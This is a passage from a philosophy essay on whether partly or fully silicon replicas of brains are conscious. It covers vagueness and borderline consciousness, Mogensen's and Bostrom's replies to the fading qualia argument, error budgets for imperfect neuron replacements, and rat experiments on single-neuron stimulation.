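These sources interact. Suppose that the admissible tolerances run from 1 to 3 percent, and that a replica has an error of 0.5 percent at the grain of neurons but 4 percent at the grain of synapses. If both grains are admissible, the replica is a borderline case even though neither error is close to a cutoff, because it passes at one grain and fails at the other under every admissible tolerance.

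Functionalists can remove some of this vagueness by measuring distances instead of setting a tolerance, and by describing unreliable switches with probabilities. But they still need a grouping and a grain, because without these they have no tables to compare. And if only some tables are enough for consciousness, they must also say which, so a precise measure of distance doesn't by itself give a precise boundary.

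If being conscious is having a certain kind of organization, then any vagueness about which systems have that organization is also vagueness about which systems are conscious. On the supervaluationist theory, any way of making one description precise would have to make the other precise in the same way. For a borderline replica, "This replica is conscious if and only if it has the right organization" would then be true however the terms were made precise, even though neither half would be.

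### Same cases without the same vagueness

A sharp concept could still, however, apply to exactly the same things as a vague physical description. Suppose everyone in a room is either 150 or 190 centimeters tall. "Tall" and "over 170 centimeters" pick out the same people, even though only "tall" is vague, because the room happens to contain no borderline cases. Similarly, "conscious" might be sharp and still apply to exactly the creatures that fit some vague neural description, provided that no actual creature is a borderline case of that description.

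Antony's view that "conscious" is sharp is compatible with a vague physical term fitting all known conscious creatures, so finding such a term would not prove that "conscious" is vague. Simon illustrates this with the hypothesis that consciousness is oscillation in the brain at roughly 40 hertz. This could mean that a system is conscious if and only if it oscillates at roughly 40 hertz, in which case "conscious" is vague because "roughly" is. Or it could mean only that a system is *determinately* conscious if and only if it *determinately* oscillates at roughly 40 hertz. A brain that is a borderline case of oscillating at roughly 40 hertz would then not be determinately conscious, but it might be determinately unconscious rather than a borderline case of consciousness.

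This blocks a quick argument from vague organization to vague consciousness. It is less help to a functionalist who wants a sharp concept, because engineers who could build the brain–rock mixtures could also build systems on the border of any vague functional description. A sharp concept of consciousness would have to divide those systems somewhere, and the vague description would not determine where. Antony (2006) argues in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and rightly so, then common versions of the identity theory, functionalism and dualism are false, because they explain consciousness by complex physical or functional properties. Simon says the leading analyses could then be at best approximately right.

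### Which property the word picks out

A replica's consciousness could also be indeterminate for a reason other than vagueness along a series. David Papineau, whose view Schwitzgebel discusses, compares "conscious" to an Inuit word for whale oil. When traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same, it was presumably indeterminate whether the old word applied, because earlier use hadn't settled whether the word meant a substance from whales or anything that looked and burned like it.

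Papineau thinks that it may likewise be indeterminate whether "conscious" refers to a neural property or to the functional property that always accompanies it in people. If so, it would be indeterminate whether even a perfect silicon isomorph is conscious, and improving the chips would not change that. Schwitzgebel is doubtful, because he thinks that our experiences share an obvious property and that the word refers to it. Functionalists have to side with Schwitzgebel, since on Papineau's view organizational invariance would not be determinately true even of exact copies.

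## Vagueness as a reply to the gradual replacement argument

A biological theorist who accepts borderline cases of consciousness can resist the fading qualia argument without accepting that Joe, the half-replaced man, is badly wrong about his own faded experience. Mogensen argues that the middle cases in the replacement series need not contain faded experience.

### One experience or none

On Mogensen's account, the original person determinately has a vivid experience of the basketball game. Once chips have replaced a good part of the brain, it is indeterminate whether the subject has that same vivid experience, and he determinately has no other, so it is indeterminate whether he has any experience. Near Robot's end of the series, he determinately has none. No one at any stage determinately sees pale pink uniforms or hears a muffled crowd.

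This description suits someone who thinks that an experience is a pattern of brain activity, much as water is liquid H₂O and not any clear, drinkable liquid. Dehaene's research suggests that conscious experience in people involves groups of neurons across the brain jointly representing one coherent scene, although he sees no reason why a simulation could not do the same. Suppose the vivid experience is one such pattern, N, and any different experience is a different pattern. Perfect chips preserve the pattern of activity, so no other pattern ever replaces N. But as chips replace neurons, it becomes less clear that the activity is *brain* activity, because the word "brain" has no exact rule for how much of the active material must be neural.

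Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace tiny pieces with gold, always keeping the shape. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze statue on the pedestal, and so it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze statue of Aristotle there, but there is determinately no bronze statue of anyone else.

To illustrate the reply, suppose we could make "brain" precise by setting the minimum share of neurons anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

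| Neurons left | If a brain needs 40% | If it needs 50% | If it needs 60% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Vivid | Vivid | Vivid | Determinately vivid |
| 55% | Vivid | Vivid | None | Indeterminate |
| 45% | Vivid | None | None | Indeterminate |
| 20% | None | None | None | Determinately none |

No subject in the table has faded experience. However we make "brain" precise, each subject either has a vivid experience and is right about it, or has no experience to be wrong about. Mogensen can therefore keep Chalmers's premise that conscious, rational beings are not badly wrong about their own experience.

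Subjects in the middle of the replacement series may still falsely believe that they are determinately conscious. Mogensen doesn't see this as a problem, because Chalmers bases his premise on what we observe in conscious beings, and we have no uncontroversial borderline cases to show how accurately such subjects judge their own consciousness.

### Replacing only the visual neurons

Suppose the surgeons replace all the neurons that encode visual information and no others, rather than choosing neurons at random. One might expect the subject to hear the crowd and feel his headache as before but see nothing, while insisting that he sees the game. He would then be conscious, rational and badly wrong about his experience, and the fading qualia argument would succeed after all.

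To avoid this, Mogensen assumes what he calls neural holism. On this view, the activity that encodes a sound or a pain produces experience only as part of a larger pattern of activity that combines information from across the brain. The subject therefore can't lose only his visual experience. He has all of the original experience, or none of it, or it is indeterminate which.

With the figures in the table, the outcome depends on how much of the network is visual. If visual neurons make up 30 percent of the network, the remaining 70 percent is enough for a brain, and the subject still sees the game vividly although silicon does all the visual processing. If they make up half, it is indeterminate whether he feels his headache, even though every neuron that encodes it is intact.

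People who go blind through damage to the visual cortex still determinately hear and feel pain, and Mogensen explains why his view is consistent with this. Their remaining neurons belong to a pattern of brain activity that contains no visual information. After the replacement, the same neurons belong to a network that contains visual information, and much of that network is silicon.

This distinction has an odd consequence. Suppose surgeons give a blind patient with a headache a perfectly working silicon visual system, which then makes up half the network. She determinately had a headache before the operation, but on Mogensen's view it seems to be indeterminate whether she has one afterward, even though the surgeons didn't touch the neurons that encode it. Her living neurons still combine sound, touch and pain much as before, so a holist has to explain why they no longer form a conscious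 pattern of their own.

### The case for holism

Mogensen derives neural holism from phenomenal holism, the view that a person's experiences at a given time are conscious only because they belong to one total experience. Neural holism follows if that total experience is an overarching pattern of brain activity and the particular experiences are parts of the pattern.

In *The Quilt of Consciousness* (2010), Tim Bayne defends a version of phenomenal holism and contrasts it with atomism, the view that the total experience consists of independently conscious states. The main argument for holism is that it explains the unity of consciousness. In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (2003), Bayne and Chalmers point out that when you see a book while feeling a pain, there is something it is like to do both together, as well as each separately. They suspect that all of a subject's experiences must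 belong to one total experience. Atomists could say that some further process always joins the separate experiences, but they would then have to explain why it never fails.

Theories of the brain basis of consciousness differ on this point. According to Bayne, global workspace theories, on which conscious information is whatever the brain broadcasts widely, suggest holism because their defenders typically hold that the workspace admits only one representation at a time. Lamme's local theory of visual experience suggests atomism. Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels go further, holding that each place where the brain processes a feature such as color or motion has its own small consciousness. Bayne objects that we rarely experience such features except as features of objects. That is a good objection to very small atoms of experience, but Mogensen also needs to exclude larger ones, such as a whole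 visual scene or a pain.

Mogensen replies that local theories also cast doubt on Chalmers's premise about introspection, since on these theories healthy people can have experiences they cannot report. But someone who accepts a local theory could keep a narrower premise about experiences that people are attending to closely, and that would still rule out Joe.

One can also reject holism without adopting a local theory. Geoffrey Lee argues in *Experiences and their Parts* that people who reject holism need not think of experiences as assembled from building blocks. Mogensen believes his version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections, because it allows the same pain to continue while the total experience around it changes. He concedes that there may be ways to reject holism and keep the introspection premise.

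His reply is most effective against Chalmers, who accepts holism with some caveats and so can't easily use the argument against a biological theorist who also accepts holism. The reply is less useful to Block, the best-known biological theorist, whose account of the brain basis of experience resembles Lamme's. Block rejects the premise about introspection instead.

In a 2024 version of the paper, Mogensen called the need for holism the greatest weakness of his reply. He was confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but wavered on whether he could believe in holism, and he said he had certainly not refuted the fading qualia argument. The published paper describes both assumptions as plausible but controversial. The case of the blind patient's headache gives some reason to share his hesitation about holism.

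### The last conscious system

Wherever we draw the line, each column of the table still contains an abrupt loss, where one subject has the vivid experience and the next has none. Supervaluationists must therefore accept that some system in the series is the last with the vivid experience. Strictly speaking, they have to reject Chalmers's premise that experience does not vanish suddenly.

Mogensen acknowledges this and replies that no claim of the form "replacing this neuron ended the experience" is true. If a brain has 10¹¹ neurons and the line could fall anywhere between 40 and 60 percent, there are about 20 billion places to draw it, and each such claim is true for at most one of them.

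Whether this is enough depends on why a sudden loss seemed objectionable. Chalmers argued that any cutoff would be arbitrary and would require a break in the laws of nature. If experience simply is brain activity, both points are weak, because the cutoff depends on how we choose to use the word "brain". Nothing special happens in nature at that point, any more than it does when a statue stops counting as bronze.

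But if experience is a further property that laws connect to the brain, those laws must either contain a sharp cutoff or be vague. The online essay *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* adds that dualists should expect such laws to be elegant, whereas laws that depended on biology would involve messy details. Mogensen's reply is therefore much easier for a physicalist to accept than for a dualist.

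The vagueness reply has a drawback for physicalists too. They have to say that whether a subject midway through the replacement has a throbbing headache is no deeper a question than whether the statue is bronze. Many people would find that about as hard to believe as Joe's mistakes.

Others deny that borderline consciousness is possible. Mogensen answers that the few explicit arguments for this denial face serious challenges. He also thinks assuming a sharp boundary comes close to begging the question against biological theories, since what counts as brain activity is obviously vague. This charge is fair against someone who merely assumes a sharp boundary, but less so against Simon and Tye, who argue from what we can conceive rather than from any view about silicon.

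### A sentence written ever more faintly

Epistemicists, who believe that vague terms have hidden sharp boundaries, can't use the reply in this form. On their view, replacing one particular neuron turns a brain into something else. If experience requires a brain, vivid experience ends with that replacement. Mogensen argues that they should not find this embarrassing, since they already believe that one neuron can determine whether something is a brain.

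Mogensen uses an analogy to explain how experience could be lost suddenly. Someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly down a page, pressing less each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence at all. The writing gets fainter, but every legible sentence describes equally bright socks. Mogensen suggests that what carries the content of an experience might similarly degrade while the content stays the same, until there is nothing left to carry it.

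On this view, Joe need not be badly wrong about his experience. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they usually attend to the blue of the sky instead. Mogensen assumes only that it is rare or difficult to notice features of an experience apart from what it represents. If Joe's experience still represents bright uniforms and a loud crowd, he is right about everything he could easily notice.

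One might object that experience is more like a photograph than a sentence. When a photograph of yellow socks fades, it shows paler socks, because the strength of the pigment represents the strength of the color. But this objection doesn't apply to perfect chips, which are more like new pigments of exactly the same colors. The pattern of activity presumably represents the scene, and the chips don't weaken that pattern.

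The analogy is less convincing about the end of the series. Nothing on the page represents Teru's socks once the last faint sentence disappears, whereas the network still encodes bright uniforms and guides what the subject says after the crucial neuron is replaced. Mogensen allows that an unconscious representation with similar content may take over. But then we need to explain why consciousness ends while the representation continues, and the disappearing sentence is not an example of that.

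Chalmers would call this a case of suddenly disappearing qualia. Mogensen agrees but denies that such a loss would be mysterious. The example of the written sentence supports him to the extent that experience is nothing over and above brain activity, as a written sentence is nothing over and above marks that people use in a certain way.

### When the pattern itself changes

Mogensen's reply depends on the pattern of activity staying the same while the material changes. In the series of mixtures between a brain and an inert rock, the transition table changes at every step, and the activity changes with it. It may still become indeterminate whether the subject has the original experience, but it is no longer clear that the subject determinately has no other experience.

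Suppose the statue's admirers keep the bronze but gradually reshape the face from Aristotle's into Plato's. Partway through, there is determinately a bronze statue, but its face is not quite Aristotle's. A slightly altered brain seems to be in a similar position. Healthy brains differ in organization, and each changes from minute to minute, yet the people who have them are determinately conscious and often have different experiences. So a subject early in the series of mixtures probably has some experience, even if it differs slightly from the original subject's.

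The faint sentence has the same limitation. Changing a system's organization is more like changing a sentence's letters than like writing it more faintly, which leaves its content alone. One wrong letter may leave a readable misspelling, or it may change the meaning, as when "yellow socks" becomes "yellow sacks".

Vagueness could still matter further along the series, where the mixtures approach the rock and it may become indeterminate whether any activity in the system combines information well enough to count as an experience. But by then the experience has probably changed or faded. This fading need not produce anyone like Joe, because the subject's judgments can change along with his experience, as they do when he falls asleep. Whether both change together depends on which parts of the organization have changed.

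Many biological theorists would say that replacing neurons with silicon always changes organization. In a report for Rethink Priorities, Christian de Weerd explains that many of them deny that a chip could do everything a neuron does. He adds that most biological views can be understood as functionalism at a finer grain. If these theorists are right, no silicon replacement keeps the relevant pattern fixed, and they cannot use Mogensen's reply to work out what subjects in the middle of the replacement series experience.

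## Unreliable parts and fractional amounts of experience

Replacing neurons with chips might change how much experience there is without changing what the experience is like. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches this possibility in *Quantity of experience* (2006) by asking how many experiences occur when two brains are in exactly the same state.

### Two identical brains

Suppose two brains are identical down to the last atom, and each would have a certain experience if the other did not exist. On the view Bostrom calls Duplication, there are two experiences that feel exactly alike. On the opposing view, Unification, there is only one experience, which both brains produce.

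The dispute between the two views is more than verbal, because copying a brain in severe pain adds a second pain if Duplication is true and adds none if Unification is true. The difference matters even more if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks the evidence suggests, because chance processes would then produce every possible brain state somewhere. If Unification is also true, every possible pain would already exist, so nobody could cause or prevent one.

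Unification would also undermine ordinary evidence. The cosmic background radiation has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, but in an infinite universe some observers will measure it as 3.1 by chance. If Duplication is true, far more experiences are of reading 2.7 than of reading 3.1, so reading 2.7 is good evidence about the temperature. If Unification is true, each distinct experience occurs only once, however many brains have it, so experiences of reading 2.7 are no more common than experiences of reading 3.1.

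These arguments show that Unification would be very inconvenient, but not that it is false. But Unification is also hard to believe, since it implies that your brain could stop producing experience tonight because a brain in a distant galaxy had already been in the same state.

Unification also has trouble with systems that are almost identical. In *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022) ask what happens if two identical computers share one experience and then drift slightly apart. The tiniest deviation might create a whole second experience. If it doesn't, the second experience has to appear either once the deviation reaches some threshold or gradually, in fractional amounts.

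### Splitting a computer

Bostrom next assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences. He imagines such a computer made of copper wires and divides every wire and gate lengthwise in stages. He starts with an imaginary plane down the middle of each wire, then puts a thin sheet of insulation there, and finally moves the two halves far apart. If Duplication is true, there are then two experiences instead of one.

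The imaginary plane changes nothing, and the halves already work independently before anyone moves them apart, so the second experience must begin when the insulation is added. No current was crossing the plane, so the insulation leaves every actual signal unchanged. It changes only what would have happened under other conditions. For example, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire before the insulation was added, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. Bostrom infers that the number of minds in a system depends on something like these unrealized possibilities, as implementation does in Chalmers's account.

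The doubling requires no extra matter. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe a computer made of water pipes, with a button that slides in a sheet to split every stream in two. Pressing the button would double the number of experiences, and pressing it again would halve the number. They offer this as a challenge to theories on which the right computation is enough for experience, regardless of what physical system performs it. A theory that tied experience to the energy of a physical field could avoid the doubling, because each half would have less energy after the split.

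### Partly finished splits

Someone could insulate the computer one piece at a time. Duplicating single gates and rejoining their outputs would not duplicate any experience, because a gate is too simple to have one. But once a separate section is large enough, and stays separate long enough, to have some experience on its own, that part of the experience exists twice. For example, there might be two complete headaches and one visual experience of a basketball game.

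The other method is to put very thin, leaky insulation everywhere at once and gradually thicken it. Bostrom models each leak as a random device that lets a signal across with probability *P*. There is no insulation when *P* is 1 and perfect insulation when *P* is 0. If the devices settle into position before the run and stay there, the computer is insulated in some places and not in others, as in the piecemeal method.

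If the devices keep switching and *P* is large, the halves will almost always interfere with each other. Very rarely, every device will block throughout the run, and the halves will work separately, but only by luck. With *P* at 0.9 and only 100 switches, the chance of this is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If implementing a computation requires some reliability, and reliability comes in degrees, then duplication seems to come in degrees too. Bostrom asks whether we should say that there are, for example, 1.78 identical experiences.

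*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) also makes the amount of an experience proportional to the number of implementations, but it counts only independent ones. If the leaky computer must contain either one or two independent implementations, the count has to jump from one to two at some point as the insulation thickens.

### A computer that gets lucky

The same question arises for a single computer with unreliable parts. An AND-gate should output 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. In Bostrom's example, a gate follows this rule with a probability of 95 percent, and otherwise a chance device inside it picks the output at random. If the device picks 0 and 1 equally often, half of its picks are right by chance. In a run of 100 operations, there is about an 8 percent chance that every output is right, but only about a 0.6 percent chance that the gates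 follow the rule every time. In more than nine in ten runs with only correct outputs, a chance device therefore picked at least one of them.

Bostrom distinguishes these runs using Colin Klein's view that implementation depends on a system's dispositions. If no device took over, the gates' reliable mechanisms produced every output and the computer implemented the program, but if some devices took over and happened to pick the right outputs, the computer only mimicked the program.

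The hard case is a gate with no reliable mechanism inside it, only a basic tendency to give the right output with probability 0.99 and the wrong one otherwise. In a series of computers, the gates could become steadily less reliable until their outputs have nothing to do with their inputs. If every gate in each computer happens to give the right output during a run, the first computer definitely implements the program and the last definitely does not.

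Unreliability affects all the gates equally, so it can't remove one fragment of the experience and leave the others. Bostrom also finds it implausible that the whole experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability. If the experience instead grew fainter, a computer whose unreliable gates happened to work correctly would still judge it to be vivid, because it passes through the same states as a reliable computer. It would then be as wrong as Joe, the half-replaced man. Bostrom concludes that the amount of experience falls while its character stays the same, so an unreliable computer might have 0.85 of an experience.

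He gives no rule for calculating this number. If each gate is right with probability *p*, a simple rule that gives 1 for perfect gates and 0 for useless ones is

quantity = 2*p* − 1.

Under this rule, a computer with 0.85 of an experience has gates that are right 92.5 percent of the time. Squaring the right-hand side gives another smooth rule, under which 0.85 of an experience corresponds to gates that are right about 96 percent of the time. The argument gives no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

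The argument also treats a deterministic program as the standard. A computer whose gates each work with probability 0.99 only approximates that program, but it exactly implements a probabilistic automaton with that probability in its transition table. A functionalist who counts noise as part of a brain's organization could say that this automaton has one full experience. Otherwise people, whose brains are noisy, might each have less than one experience, and someone with a less noisy brain would have a larger fraction of one.

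Another objection is that experience depends only on what actually happens. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports Klein's supporting point that anesthetics presumably work by stopping activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by altering neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. On this view, every lucky run has one full experience, and the insulating sheet never created a second one. But a box of pure randomizers that happened to produce the right sequence would also have a full experience, which few functionalists would accept.

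### One toothache

Suppose a computer has a toothache with an intensity of 8 out of 10. The pain could diminish in several ways as its logic gates become less reliable.

| Change | Strength of pain | Number of pains | Determinately in pain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Lower intensity | 2.4 | 1 | Yes |
| Lower quantity | 8 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Indeterminacy | 8, if there is any | Indeterminate between 0 and 1 | No |

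A less intense toothache hurts less, whereas a toothache reduced in quantity hurts just as much but there is less of that pain, just as there is less pain when one person has a toothache than when two do. Ten computers that each have 0.3 of a toothache in quantity contain as much pain as three people who each have a whole one.

Bostrom considers the alternative that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable computer implements the program. He suggests that fractions could then make our ordinary concept of a mind more precise. This would work only if the fractions corresponded to determinate facts. If nothing about the computer makes 0.3 a better figure than 0.4, choosing 0.3 doesn't help us judge how bad it would be to run the computer.

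### What happens to the last neuron

Bostrom uses fractional quantities to answer the fading qualia argument. If the quantity of Joe's experience has fallen, he still sees bright uniforms and hears a loud crowd, so he is right about what his experience is like. He can't detect the smaller quantity, but neither can anyone tell by introspection whether an exact duplicate of their experience exists elsewhere. *The partial brain thought experiment* (Mallah 2009) gives a different account, in which consciousness becomes more and more partial instead of fading.

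Bostrom's example of computers with unreliable parts shows at most that experience could diminish in quantity alone. It gives no reason to think that this would happen in Chalmers's replacement series, where perfect chips replace neurons and so the parts become no less reliable. Bostrom claims only to have undermined one argument for organizational invariance, and he allows that the principle may be plausible on other grounds.

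Mogensen objects that the view must account for the end of the series as well as for Joe. If every fall in quantity preserves the character of the experience, then Robot, the all-silicon system, is conscious. If the character survives only until the final step, vivid experience disappears suddenly. Chalmers claims that this is implausible, and Bostrom does not dispute it.

Bostrom could accept that a vivid experience disappears at the final step but deny that much is lost. If the quantity of experience is proportional to the share of neurons left, and the brain began with 10¹¹ of them, replacing the last one removes a hundred-billionth of an experience. Similarly, if people in a town recover from severe headaches one at a time, the last headache may be severe until it ends, but the total declines gradually. This answers the worry about a break in the laws of nature. However, the last headache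 in the town is a whole headache, and a hundred-billionth of a headache is much harder to understand.

### Brains that split gradually

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Conscious Sorites Paradox*, raises a similar puzzle with the Ebborians, imaginary creatures whose brains are flat sheets of conducting polymer. They reproduce by splitting down the thickness of the sheet. As one brain splits into two, each half's influence on the other declines continuously, and it is unclear when one Ebborian becomes two. Yudkowsky was discussing quantum mechanics, in which one version of the world also separates gradually from another, but he argues that the puzzle would arise in a classical universe too.

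He would like to say that there is no definite fact about when the second person appears. He hesitates because he has found no way to make sense of the universe's order without comparing how many people are in orderly and disorderly states. Bostrom's argument about temperature readings depends on the same kind of counting. A reader suggested that a half-split Ebborian might be 1.5 people. A fraction is easier to use in such a count, because an indeterminate number gives only a range.

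In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson distinguish two possibilities without choosing between them. The number of subjects might be intermediate, such as exactly 0.3589, or it might be indeterminate whether there is a subject at all. Suppose a brain's global workspace, the system that broadcasts information widely, supports no subject at size 1,000 and one subject at size 2,000. Even if every size in between gives a definite fraction, the fraction could rise in a straight line or along a curve.

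Schwitzgebel and Nelson grant that people may be right to be more skeptical of fractions than of indeterminacy, because it is not obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. They also doubt that a single number can always describe how many subjects there are. They imagine an artificial mind spread over an orbiting computer and 200 robots. It could be one subject if its parts were closely connected and 201 if they were not. If the connections were somewhere in between, calling the system 101 subjects would make it sound like 101 ordinary people. Bostrom's cases are simpler because all the copies have the same experience, so there is only one thing to count.

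### Parts that work 99 percent of the time

A part that works 99 percent of the time could make the system's organization deviate slightly, or it could give the system a 99 percent chance of having exactly the right organization. Which it does depends on how the part fails.

Suppose a surgeon replaces one of a patient's neurons with a chip picked at random from a batch in which 99 of every 100 chips are perfect copies of the neuron and the other is dead. The patient has a 99 percent chance of keeping her exact functional organization. She will have whatever experience goes with the chip she received, not 99 percent of an experience.

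If the chip instead misfires at random on one use in a hundred, she is certainly a near-isomorph of her former self, even on a day without misfires. With no limit on the future, the bisimilarity distance also separates the two cases.

Bostrom's gates with chance devices are harder to classify. If a device takes over on 2 percent of occasions and picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, the gate is right 99 percent of the time, and its input-output table is the same as that of a gate with a basic 0.99 tendency to be right. Yet on Bostrom's account, a run in which no device takes over produces one full experience, while an equally flawless run with the other gates produces only a fraction of one. The quantity of experience therefore depends on what happens inside the gates. A functionalist who thinks a gate-level description is detailed enough has to treat the two computers alike.

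The chance that a large system has the exact organization is not much help in working out what the system experiences while many of its parts are misfiring. If a billion parts each go wrong independently on 1 percent of steps, about ten million are wrong at any given step, and the chance that all billion are right starts with more than four million zeros after the decimal point. It is therefore better to treat frequent random errors as a deviation in organization, and to speak of a chance of exact sameness only when a part's condition is fixed before the experience begins and stays the same throughout.

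## Gradual replacement when every part is copied with small errors

Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time, as in Chalmers's series, but each chip behaves slightly differently from the neuron it replaces. Every step then changes the brain's organization as well as its material. If the person's experience has changed by the end, biological theorists can attribute the change to the silicon, and functionalists to the errors.

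### An error budget

Call the original person *x*₀ and the system with *n* chips *x*ₙ, and suppose that each replacement moves the organization by at most *d*. By the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

distance from *x*₀ to *x*ₙ ≤ *n* × *d*.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. To guarantee that the finished silicon brain is within 0.01 of the original, each step must therefore be no larger than

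0.01 / 86,000,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹³.

The budget is much looser if errors can cancel. Suppose each chip adds a little to some running total or subtracts a little from it, and that the errors are independent and average zero. The typical size of the total then grows with the square root of *n*, which is about 293,000 for a whole brain. A typical total of 0.01 allows errors of

0.01 / 293,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸

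per chip. This is no longer a guarantee, since about one brain in three built this way would still end up more than 0.01 from the original.

Neither figure predicts how accurate real chips would have to be. The smaller one covers the worst case, in which every error pushes the same way and nothing in the brain compensates. The larger one assumes independent errors that average zero, but chips from one production line are likely to share a fault. Engineers also could not measure *d* by testing a single chip, because *d* measures a change in the whole brain, where the surrounding neurons might correct or magnify the chip's error.

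The meaning of the figures also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose all of a chip's firing probabilities are off by 0.01, and every neuron has the same number of entries in the brain's transition table.

| Distance between organizations | One such chip | 86 billion such chips |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between entries | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.01 |
| Largest difference between entries | 0.01 | 0.01 |
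| Bisimilarity distance, with no limit on the future | 1 | 1 |

If distance is the average difference across components, a chip with errors of 0.01 adds only 1.2 × 10⁻¹³, so it meets the seemingly strict limit for each replacement. If distance is the largest difference, the first chip reaches the limit for the whole process, and later chips with errors of the same size add nothing. The bisimilarity distance jumps to 1 at the first chip, assuming that the labels list every component and the chip keeps getting chances to err. A functionalist therefore needs to specify which distance experience varies with before judging whether the overall limit is easy or impossible to meet.

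### Fading that people can report

Chalmers rejects fading because Joe, the half-replaced man, would insist that his faint experience was vivid. This argument assumes perfect chips, which leave Joe's reports and judgments unchanged. With imperfect chips, a half-replaced person at a game might say that the uniforms look washed out and the crowd sounds far away. If her experience has faded to match, she is right about it, and her case is no stranger than falling asleep. So the argument doesn't show that fading is implausible when the chips are imperfect.

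The errors might instead affect the parts of the brain that form judgments about experience. The person could then call her experience vivid after it had faded, or say it had faded when it hadn't. Chalmers's premise doesn't rule this out, because it covers only beings whose cognitive mechanisms are unimpaired.

A version of the argument survives if the errors are too small to impair anyone's judgment. Suppose we could place experiences and judgments about them on a single scale. Let *m* be the most by which a conscious, rational and unimpaired person can be wrong about her experience, and let *j* be the most by which her judgments change during the replacement. Her experience is within *m* of her judgment at the start and also at any later stage where she is still conscious. Her experiences at the two times therefore differ by at most

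*j* + 2*m*.

If *j* and *m* are both small, her experience stays vivid for as long as she has any, so it could end only by vanishing suddenly, which Chalmers also considers implausible. One imperfect chip might push her brain past a bifurcation, but then her brain activity and probably her judgments would change abruptly too, so *j* would not be small.

This version needs no assumption about silicon, but it has the same weakness as the original. A biological theorist can say that introspection becomes unreliable in a partly silicon brain, which makes *m* large. If the errors build up until *j* is large, the argument allows her experience to fade as far as her judgments do. It then gives no reason to think that the final, all-silicon system is conscious.

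The dancing qualia argument, in which a switch alternates between a neural circuit and a silicon one, changes in a similar way. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that nobody could switch between a biological controller and an artificial one without sudden changes in cognition and behavior at some level of detail. He is probably right, but the person need not be able to notice those changes. Nobody would notice a spike that arrived a tenth of a millisecond late, for example, even though it is a change in what a cell does. If flipping the switch changed the person's experience from red to blue while disturbing the brain no more than that, the case would be as strange as the one Chalmers describes, but it would not be strange if the disturbance were large enough for the person to notice.

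Chalmers says there is no point in actually performing the switch experiment, because with a perfect circuit the person is bound to report no change. With an imperfect circuit, the person might report one. But if surgeons also tested a circuit of living neurons with exactly the same errors as the silicon one, the person would give the same reports about both. The experiment could therefore reveal an effect of the errors, but not of the material.

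### What one extra spike does

Brain activity varies from moment to moment even when a person's surroundings stay the same, and people notice no corresponding change in what they feel. One might infer that deviations of that size don't change experience, and that a replica whose errors are no larger would feel what the original feels.

Neuroscientists have measured how large these deviations are. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, asked what happens if one neuron fires one extra spike, the brief electrical pulse with which neurons signal. They recorded from 40 neurons in the area of cortex that handles whisker touch in anesthetized rats, and injected tiny pulses of current that imitated incoming signals. Combining the results with published measurements of real signals, they estimated that one incoming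 signal raises a neuron's chance of firing by about 0.019. Each neuron connects to roughly 1,500 others, so one extra spike causes about

0.019 × 1,500 ≈ 28

extra spikes in the neurons it connects to, give or take 13.

If this growth continued, five rounds would produce about 17 million extra spikes. The growth stops because extra excitatory and inhibitory spikes increasingly cancel each other. The network settles into a state where it loses spikes as fast as it gains them, compared with what would otherwise have happened.

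To check the estimate, London and colleagues triggered single spikes in one neuron while recording from others nearby with a probe. Across ten experiments and 13,000 stimuli, the neighbors' firing rates rose by 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second in the first 10 to 20 milliseconds, compared with a predicted rise of 0.04 to 0.08. They calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts between otherwise identical trials, whereas a typical incoming signal moves it by about 1 millivolt. They caution that anesthesia may affect some of their results and that their analysis assumed neurons add up their inputs.

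Two runs of the same brain that differ by a single spike soon have quite different spike patterns. If experience depended on the exact pattern, chance would constantly alter it. London and colleagues conclude that the cortex probably carries information in average firing rates across large populations, which one spike barely affects. A functionalist could suppose that experience also depends on those averages, which an imperfect copy could match closely.

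But averages may leave out too much, because single neurons can influence behavior. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, trained rats to respond when they felt weak electrical stimulation of the whisker area, then made single neurons fire short trains of spikes. The rats responded more often on these trials than on trials with no stimulation, and on average the stimulation induced a response about 5 percent of the time. Neurons that were probably inhibitory had stronger and more variable effects than those that were probably excitatory, whose effects were weak.

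The effect also depends on where the neuron is. When Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) stimulated single cells in the thalamus, which relays whisker signals to the cortex, rats responded no more often than without stimulation. In *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, Borst and Houweling (2018) concluded that detection depends disproportionately on interneurons, which are mostly inhibitory, and on deep-layer neurons that respond strongly to touch.

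A rat's response shows that it detected something, though we can only guess what it felt. But these results count against any distance measure that treats all neurons alike. They also cast doubt on the proposal about averages. A population average may be too coarse for Chalmers's principle because it can omit a burst in one cell that sometimes determines whether a rat responds.

### Whether noise shows tolerance

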